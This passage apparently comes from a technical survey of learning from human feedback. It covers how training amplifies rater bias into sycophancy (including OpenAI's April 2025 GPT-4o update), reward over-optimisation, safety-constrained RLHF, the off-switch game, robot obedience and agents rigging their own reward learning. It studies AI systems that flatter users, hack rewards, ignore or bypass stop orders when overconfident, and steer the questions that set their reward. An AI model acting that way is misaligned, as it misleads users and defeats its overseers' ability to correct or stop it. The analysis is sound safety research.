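where m₁ is the average of exp(λr) among responses with the behaviour and m₀ the average among the rest. At λ = 5, the opening example has m₁ = 2.73, m₀ = 1 and Z = 1.86, which gives a rise of 23 points.

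Shapira and colleagues point out that a confident base policy is protected from amplification because the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero. The last column of the table shows that this protection is only partial. A policy that initially agrees 1% of the time rises to only 2.7% when λ = 5, but to 36% when λ = 20.

When optimisation is weak, the behaviour's frequency p changes by approximately λ × p(1 − p) × the gap in mean reward between responses with and without the behaviour. In the example at λ = 1, this is 0.25 × 0.2, or five percentage points.

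Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. If U is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than a given response, the change is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)). With N = 9, the system returns a top-scoring response nine times as often as the base policy would, and a median one about 1/28 as often. For large N, the behaviour's frequency after selection therefore depends mainly on how common it is among the very highest-scoring responses.

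### What counts as rater bias

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to the raters by pairing every agreeing response with every correcting one. They define bias as the average log-odds, across these pairs, that raters prefer the agreeing response. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and there are enough answers, this average equals the gap in mean reward, so a positive bias means weak optimisation will increase sycophancy. A large enough bias guarantees this increase even if the model is slightly wrong.

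The average log-odds of choosing agreement can be negative even when raters choose it in most comparisons. Suppose that for nine in ten agreeable answers, raters prefer the answer to any correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is such blatant flattery that they reject it 99% of the time. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09. If bias is defined by the average log-odds, these raters are biased against agreement.

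Starting from even odds, sycophancy falls only while λ is below about 0.1. Above that, training has almost eliminated blatant flattery and increasingly favours the subtler kind. At λ = 5, the policy agrees 87% of the time, whereas a developer who checked only the mean rewards would have predicted a decrease.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when people label responses to their own prompts, but they have not tested this.

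Their experiments used questions to which the user had added a wrong guess or an unfounded objection. For each prompt, a language model was told to write 64 responses agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The instructions to agree may also have made the responses more encouraging in style, which could explain part of the difference in reward.

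### Evidence that people prefer agreement

The 55% in the opening example is realistic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, but no feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

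They next collected 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive, sycophantic responses that endorsed them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic response to a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic one 45% of the time. Crowd workers who could not look anything up also mostly preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The test was demanding because each sycophantic response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

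Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the policy became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. Best-of-N selection with up to 32 responses reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but the selected responses were still more sycophantic than those selected with a reward model instructed to value truth. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training probably contributed too.

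### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

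The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Users rate one response at a time instead of comparing several, but training magnifies a bias in ratings just as it magnifies a bias in comparisons.

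Suppose, for illustration, that the primary reward favours correcting the user by 0.2 and user feedback favours agreeing by 0.5. With a weight of 0.3 on user feedback, the total reward favours correction by 0.05. With a weight of 0.5, it favours agreement by 0.05. At λ = 20, if the model was equally likely to correct or agree before training, this small change raises the share of agreeable answers from 27% to 73%.

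OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process and launched the model because users had responded well. The trial measured the same kind of approval that had gone into the reward, so it was poorly suited to showing that users approved of the wrong things.

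OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

### Measurements from 2026

Researchers at Meta have since questioned how strongly people prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far responses in three human preference datasets validated the user's claims:

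| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak and note that it is often strongest when the user is right. But when two responses differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. If people also preferred the more agreeable response 59% of the time when the user was mistaken, the bias would be larger than in the opening example.

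Some preference datasets do seem to favor agreement with invalid claims. When such claims concerned morality or personal relationships, the preferred response in Chatbot Arena was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than the reverse, by a margin of 23.4 points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose designers recruited people in five countries to study diverse values. Who labels the data, and under what instructions, may therefore matter a great deal.

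The Meta team also watched a bias grow during training. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness, that they considered likely to reward agreement, and wrote criteria for each. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using an AI judge to apply the criteria. One set of criteria called for rewarding responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they compared a model trained to show it with one trained to show its opposite. The average difference in inappropriate agreement was 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000. With randomly chosen values, the difference was positive for some and negative for others.

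Other 2026 studies trace sycophancy through the stages of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters before and after preference training. The percentages show how often each model was sycophantic:

| Model | Abandons a correct answer | Agrees with the user's opinion | Protects the user's self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
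| SmolLM3 | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates examples of good responses. These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, which predicts a decrease wherever the learned reward favours correction. They contradict the common view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least for these models.

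Human preferences could still have had an earlier influence, because other AI models, already trained on preferences, wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure this influence.

How much sycophancy is already present before further training also depends on the kind. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of open models from five families. Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable person's. But when a user objected without giving a reason, base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often. If the user also named an alternative, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers about as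 readily as loosely held ones.

Developers can evidently keep sycophancy low. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompts designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Sycophancy rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near the low end. Adding a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate in every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and prompts were synthetic, so these rates do not measure how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use.

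### Over-optimisation

Strong optimisation can also do harm when every comparison label is correct, because a reward model fitted to limited data still makes errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs without mistakes, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and took the large model's score of the results as the true reward.

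The true reward first rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward closely followed

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-N formula from tests with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

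Random errors alone would not necessarily cause a decline. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scored two points above average would have an expected true reward one point above average. Optimisation would be half as effective as it appeared, but it would not make responses worse on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that there must be another cause, such as errors that are larger among unusual responses. One example is the feeding robot that moved its spoon behind the patient's head.

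Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than none. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, follow the same kind of curve, and that correcting for response length did not prevent the decline.

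How far it is worth optimising with a given amount of data remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(K, log M)

where K is the permitted KL divergence and M the number of comparisons. The divergence limits how selective the policy can be. The data limit how many responses the learner knows anything about, and the best of M normally distributed values grows only as the square root of log M. K should therefore rise in step with log M. A smaller K wastes data, and a larger one invites over-optimisation.

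By this formula, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would increase the achievable gain by only about 12%. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and up to 300,000 comparisons. However, the simulated rater also defined the true reward in both this study and Gao and colleagues' experiments, so neither could measure the harm from a bias that raters share. Collecting more comparisons would not correct such a bias.

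### Penalties, early stopping and ensembles

The usual safeguard, a KL penalty for moving away from the base policy, limits good and bad changes alike. In the opening example, strengthening the penalty by lowering λ from 20 to 5 reduces sycophantic answers from 98% to 73%. But if raters rightly prefer some other response 60% of the time, the same change reduces how often the policy gives it from almost always to 88%. As *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, the penalty restricts the search but does not correct the reward. The paper also notes that some recent large-scale training for reasoning has dropped the penalty.

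Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not produce a higher true reward at any given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from periodically replacing the base policy in the penalty with a more recent policy than from using a fixed or gradually weakening penalty.

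Early stopping requires a measure of quality other than the learned reward, which kept rising in Wu's best-of-N test even when the labels contained no information. It works best when the true reward improves before it declines. Sycophancy in the opening example increases from the first step, so stopping early only limits the damage.

Ensembles use disagreement as a warning. Developers train several reward models and give less reward to responses on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of doing this are versions of one cautious reward:

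r_cautious = −(1/λ) × log(average of exp(−λr))

where the average is over the ensemble. When λ is small, this is close to the mean score, and when λ is very large, it approaches the lowest score. Between these extremes, it is roughly the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. If two models score a response 1 and 3, its cautious reward at λ = 1 is 1.57, so it loses to a response that both score 1.8.

An ensemble of reward models helps when the models make different mistakes. *PIRA* (2025), which proposes another way to make reward models more robust, describes the protection from ensembles as partial. If all the models learn from the same biased answers, each will learn the same gap of 0.2 in favour of agreement, and comparing their scores will not reveal the bias.

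A more targeted remedy is to penalise agreement itself. Shapira and colleagues subtract a fixed amount c from the reward of any response that endorses a user's false belief:

c = max(0, (1/λ) × log(m₁/m₀))

In the opening example, c is 0.2, which cancels the bias and keeps the policy at 50%. They prove that this correction gives the policy closest to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, among all policies no more sycophantic than the base policy. It therefore preserves as much as possible of whatever else the policy learned in training.

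The correction has not been tested in training, and it needs a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them. Under strong optimisation, a policy could learn to endorse a belief through selective framing that the detector misses. The penalty also does nothing about sycophancy already in the base policy, which accounted for most of the sycophancy in Yang and colleagues' models. A cruder penalty on all agreement would discourage the model from accepting valid corrections, a danger that *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns about.

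The remaining option is to change the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters, checking how often the preferred response endorses a mistaken claim, and reweighting the comparisons before training. They have not yet trained a model on data corrected this way.

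## What the errors mean for systems that ask, defer and stop

A learned reward will always contain some errors, so the obvious safeguard is to have a person who continues to answer the system's questions and can correct it or switch it off. This safeguard depends on four conditions, none of which learning from comparisons guarantees. The person must be able to say that an option is unacceptable, and must see the dangerous options before the system tries them. The system must heed a stop order and have no incentive to influence what the person says.

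### Ranking two dangerous options

Suppose raters find one chatbot answer less harmful than another 90% of the time. At β = 1, the second answer's harm score is 2.2 higher. The scores could be −3.2 and −1, or 1 and 3.2. If a positive score means an answer is unacceptable, both answers are acceptable in the first case and unacceptable in the second. More comparisons between these two answers would not show which case is true.

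In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected the missing information separately. Crowd workers first labelled each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and as unsafe otherwise. They then ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A refusal to explain how to become a serial killer could therefore rank below another response for helpfulness but above it for harmlessness.

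The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model C, with the loss

−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − Σ log σ(s × C(response))

where the sum runs over both responses, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. If both answers in the example carry the label "safe", this term is 0.35 for scores of −3.2 and −1, but 4.55 for scores of 1 and 3.2.

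Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero. The weight on the cost rises while the policy breaks this limit and falls once the policy meets it.

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, through three rounds of this training. On their test prompts, crowd workers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The model's helpfulness rating from human comparisons also rose by 364 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 89% of comparisons with the original.

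Separate questions also made raters more consistent. They agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness rankings and 66.5% of safety rankings, but on only 61.7% of overall preferences. A model trained on overall preferences became more helpful but improved much less in harmlessness. Some of the fall in harmful responses probably came from better prompts, though, because from the second round on, researchers attacked the model and added the successful attacks to its training.

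### What a cost model can miss

The cost model is also a fitted model, and the policy can exploit its errors. The cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two.

The limit also applies only to the average cost. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, and the policy meets the limit. A stricter limit on the average would rule out this case, but many harmless responses could still offset one terrible one.

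Later methods change this constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires high confidence that the policy is within the limit, since a policy can pass a test on a finite sample by luck. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) says that RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and that SafeDPO reaches a similar goal without reinforcement learning. With any of these constraints, the system still learns what counts as harm from raters' judgements, so it can miss harms they overlooked.

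*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that a cost model trained on comparisons must give one of two harmless responses a higher cost. In its examples, the older cost model scores two safe responses as unsafe, at 0.80 and 0.70, while a new one scores them 0.05 and 0.35. The objection is only partly right, because the safety labels push both scores below zero, the line between safe and unsafe, and one can be higher than the other without crossing it. The new cost model is trained on labels with ordinary supervised learning. But when Dai and colleagues used the scores of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less, so the comparisons seem useful too.

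In robotics, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, combined labels and comparisons for people walking in a powered exoskeleton. Users compared each gait with the previous one and also gave it a label such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". The learner then tried only gaits for which

predicted utility + κ × standard deviation > border of "bad"

Suppose a gait's predicted utility is 0.2 below the border, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An optimistic learner with κ = 0.5 would try it, but a cautious one with κ = −0.45 would not. In simulations, the cautious learner tried fewer bad gaits and predicted preferences among the acceptable ones about as well as an unrestricted search did. Li and colleagues designed the method for cases where bad gaits cause discomfort and an occasional one is tolerable. They also expected labels to be noisier than comparisons, because users must remember every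 earlier gait to label consistently.

### Disasters that never appear in a query

Labels help only if the person sees the dangerous option. Suppose one trajectory in 10,000 is catastrophic. A set of 5,000 random pairs contains 10,000 trajectories, and the chance that none of them is catastrophic is 0.9999^10,000, or 37%. The set would need about 15,000 pairs to have a 95% chance of including at least one catastrophic trajectory.

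Tests on random pairs would not reveal the gap either. A reward model that scored every catastrophe wrongly and everything else correctly would still rank at least 99.98% of pairs correctly. Training on its scores could then make the catastrophe common, much as the feeding robot learned to move its spoon behind the patient's head.

To show people an option, a real robot may have to carry it out. Merker and colleagues point out that running arbitrary trajectories is unsafe without a filter, but with one, people see only acceptable behaviour. A reward model fitted to such data gives too much reward to behaviour that people would reject. In their own study, they showed the queries in simulation.

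Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a way to ask about dangerous behaviour that nobody has carried out. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then uses this model to invent trajectories, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Comparisons could take the place of these labels. The method looks for four kinds of trajectory:

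- ones on which several reward networks disagree
- ones with the highest predicted reward, which expose behaviour that the reward model wrongly likes
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of danger
- ones unlike anything the user has labelled before

Trajectories with the highest predicted reward could have exposed the feeding robot's mistake before anyone trained a policy on the reward.

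In a navigation task with a trap, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two standard methods, whose queries covered only behaviour in the training environment, recognised no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. But Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that agents rarely came near the trap in training and started close to it in the test. They also had a program that knew the true reward, rather than a person, answer every query.

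Invented behaviour can be too strange to judge, so ReQueST has a setting for how closely its trajectories must follow the environment model. In the navigation task, the setting had to allow unrealistic situations, because realistic ones would never have included the trap. In a car-racing game, strictly realistic trajectories worked best.

Reddy and colleagues trained their environment model on random exploration, which can itself enter unsafe states. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used careful human exploration instead. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated 3D arena where an agent had to collect apples without falling off the edge. Giving feedback on invented trajectories took only another ten hours. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the contractors caused most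 of the remaining falls.

When Rahtz and colleagues removed every human trajectory that contained a fall, the final agent was not significantly less safe. The negative feedback that contractors gave whenever the agent came close to the edge may have been enough. This works for a cliff because people recognise the danger from a distance, but it would not work for a danger that the environment model cannot represent or that the person watching does not recognise.

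### Why an uncertain system might accept a stop order

If nobody foresaw the danger, a person can still try to stop the system. But a system that maximises a fixed reward has a reason to prevent this, because it cannot earn the reward once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that the system's uncertainty about the reward can remove this reason.

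"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot considering an action that is worth U to a person, where the robot does not know U. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. A person who never errs will allow the action exactly when U is positive, so letting them decide is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as much as either alternative.

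Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, while letting the person decide is worth 7, because the person blocks the action when it would be worth −10. A robot that has the same goals as the person will therefore leave the switch alone.

However, if the person decides wrongly with probability e in either case, letting them decide is worth only 7 − 10e, so the robot prefers to act at once if e is above 30%. In general, when the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot's best guess. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, it won't defer to a person who errs 2% of the time.

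Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × P(overruled)

S is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, averaged over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the benefit of consulting someone who responds to the real value of the action. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled its best guess at random.

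A system is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. The same reasoning is dangerous when the car wrongly judges a competent adult to be as unreliable as a toddler.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

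Developers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) says that a solution must let people switch the system off safely, without the system blocking or causing the shutdown, and must keep the system effective the rest of the time.

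The original game also has only one round, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the off switch, gather the information it needs and then decide for itself.

### How a wrong human model removes the doubt

The argument holds only if the robot's uncertainty is justified by the evidence, but a wrong model of the human can make the robot far too certain. Suppose a robot starts out undecided whether a plan is good or bad, and three answers each favour "good" by 9 to 1. If the errors in the answers are independent, the odds multiply to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. But if one bias affected all three answers, perhaps because every query showed the same misleading view, the second and third only repeat the first, and the correct odds are 9 to 1.

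Let a good plan be worth 1 and a bad one −5, and suppose that people wrongly allow or stop a plan 10% of the time:

| How the robot treats the three answers | Odds that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of letting the person decide | Odds after a stop order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 729 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 81 to 1 |
| One shared bias | 9 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1 to 1 |

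With the correct odds, the robot lets the person decide, and a stop order leaves it unsure enough about the plan to give it up. If the odds are inflated, the robot prefers to bypass the person. If it receives a stop order anyway, it considers a mistaken order 81 times as likely as a bad plan and carries on.

Repeating the stop order might not help. By the robot's calculation, it would take three independent orders to bring the odds down to 1 to 1, and it could reasonably treat three orders from one person as a single mistake. The robot would also assign little value to further questions, because a rule that uses information gain to decide when to stop asking relies on the same inflated odds.

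A simple safeguard is to count each answer as less than one independent answer when it may share an error with others. But the robot cannot tell from the answers alone how much of their error is shared, so developers would have to vary the conditions, for instance by asking different people or showing the plan from another angle. They could also make the robot obey every stop order whatever it believes, which protects against the robot's errors but would also let a toddler stop a moving car.

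### Obedience when the candidate rewards are wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how much reward a person loses when a robot obeys blindly. In its setup, the person orders an action at every step, and the robot either follows the order or chooses another action. The robot infers the person's reward from all the orders so far. If the robot's model is correct, choosing the best action under the inferred reward is on average at least as good as obeying, and better if the person sometimes errs. As the robot learns, it eventually follows only the orders that are the best available choice.

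This advantage can disappear when the robot's model is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated robots that used the maximum-likelihood reward and considered either too few or too many features:

| Features the robot considers | Obedience compared with a correct model | Result compared with always obeying |
|---|---|---|
| Some relevant ones missing | Lower | Can be worse |
| All relevant ones, plus irrelevant ones | Higher | Better |

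A robot whose model of human preferences lacks a feature will treat orders that depend on that feature as mistakes. Suppose a hospital robot's model assumes that routes differ only in speed. The robot can take a slow, a medium or a fast route, and a nurse orders the medium one because that route avoids a ward of sleeping patients. The fast route is best if speed is good and the slow route is best if speed is bad, so no preference about speed alone makes the medium route the best choice. The robot will therefore treat the order as a mistake and disobey.

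Worse, because of the missing feature, a robot that also estimates how reliable the nurse is would see many of the nurse's orders as errors. It would conclude that the nurse is unreliable and, by the reasoning of the off-switch game, defer less when it most needs correction.

Assuming the wrong β did not harm the maximum-likelihood robot, because changing β only rescales the inferred reward. It did affect the robot that combines orders with prior beliefs, which is optimal when its model is correct. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that this second method may not be the best in practice, and that robots should err toward considering too many features rather than too few.

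### Noticing that no candidate reward fits

An order that no candidate reward can explain is also a sign that the robot may lack a feature. Milli and colleagues turned this into a test. The robot obeys the first ten orders, but for each one it also works out whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always follow a single order, since some reward will usually explain it. If the robot would have refused a noticeable share of the ten, it probably lacks a feature and should continue to obey.

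In simulations, this robot did better than the standard one when features were missing and equally well when none were. Merker and colleagues mention related methods in which a robot estimates how well its candidate rewards explain a person's behavior and flags any behavior those rewards can't explain. Xing's cycle condition can similarly be used to detect comparisons that no single reward function fits.

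These checks detect only feedback that doesn't fit any of the candidate reward functions. In the earlier toy-box example, a preference for red explains the answers as well as a preference for size does, so the checks would not flag the wrong one. They can miss a shared bias in the same way. The checks also become weaker as the set of candidates grows, because a flexible reward network can explain almost any order. Adding features therefore makes the robot more obedient but any remaining gap harder to notice.

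A failed check does not show what is wrong with the model. Suppose a model predicts that a person will contradict the fitted reward in 10 of 100 answers, give or take 3, and the person contradicts it in 30. The reward may be missing a feature, or the person may be less careful than the model assumes. The safe response is for the robot to ask the person and obey in the meantime, because treating the extra contradictions as carelessness would make it defer less.

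### Learners that can influence the answers

A system that asks questions can also affect what people say. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward while trying to maximise it. Such an agent may gain by steering the learning towards rewards that are easier to satisfy.

In their example, a child can become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal a parent recommends. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to a child with that goal, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 to a child with that one. If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", they will ask their mother, which means they are choosing a goal rather than learning one. Even if asking her takes 1 off the reward under either goal, the child ends up with 9 instead of 1.

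Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would prevent this. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's behaviour cannot change the average of the reward functions it expects to learn. It is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts the agent can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the reverse is not always true.

Suppose each parent answers by an independent coin toss. Whichever parent the child asks, the answer will be "banker" half the time, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask still determines the answer, so the process is not uninfluenceable. It would be uninfluenceable if both parents always gave the same answer.

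An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and will be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap which side's win it is rewarded for, so that it gets its reward when its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because the reward is still equally likely to depend on a win for white or for black. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

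They also trained simulated agents on a version of the career problem in which the agent has to walk to a parent to ask. The mother's answer counted as correct. A second agent instead used the answer the mother would give if asked:

| What the parents would say | What the first agent learned to do | Reward it expected | Its correct reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walk to the mother to hear what it already knew | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
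| Both "doctor" | Avoid asking and take the banker's money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Two independent coin tosses | Ask the father, who was closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the first agent could predict the answer and avoided the question, because not asking left it with half of the banker's reward.

The same incentive can affect the wording of a query. Suppose a cleaning robot can earn a reward of 8 if its owner wants a quick tidy and 2 if the owner wants a deep clean. Owners ask for a quick tidy 50% of the time when the wording is neutral and 70% of the time when it is leading. If the robot adopts whatever goal the owner names, leading wording raises its expected reward from 5 to 6.2.

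A robot that correctly allowed for the wording would gain nothing from the leading question. Suppose half of all owners want a quick tidy. When asked the leading question, 95% of them say so, but so do 45% of the others. The robot should then put the probability that an owner wants a quick tidy at 68% after hearing "quick tidy" and 8% after hearing "deep clean". Weighted by how likely each answer is, the average is still 50%. So an accurate human model removes the incentive in this case, and a model that ignores the effect of wording restores it.

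Most systems described so far do not plan to change their reward. A learner that picks queries by information gain is not rewarded for getting one answer rather than another, and a separate process trains the policy. The risk is greater when the same agent asks the questions and receives the reward that the answers determine. Sycophancy shows that ordinary training can favour responses that win approval even when the system has no plan to change its reward.

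Armstrong and colleagues propose a general remedy, which is to make the reward depend on what people would have said if the agent had behaved in some fixed, harmless way. In one version, the agent must maximise the reward that somebody would have written down in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still interfere with what the person actually writes, but that doesn't change what they would have written. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable in theory, but the agent would need to predict those hypothetical answers accurately, and developers would have to define precisely what counts as asking and who counts as the person.

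The remedy also conflicts with keeping a person in the loop. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The agent may gain by provoking or preventing a correction that can change its reward, but if no later correction can change the reward, developers have to get the definition right before they switch the agent on.
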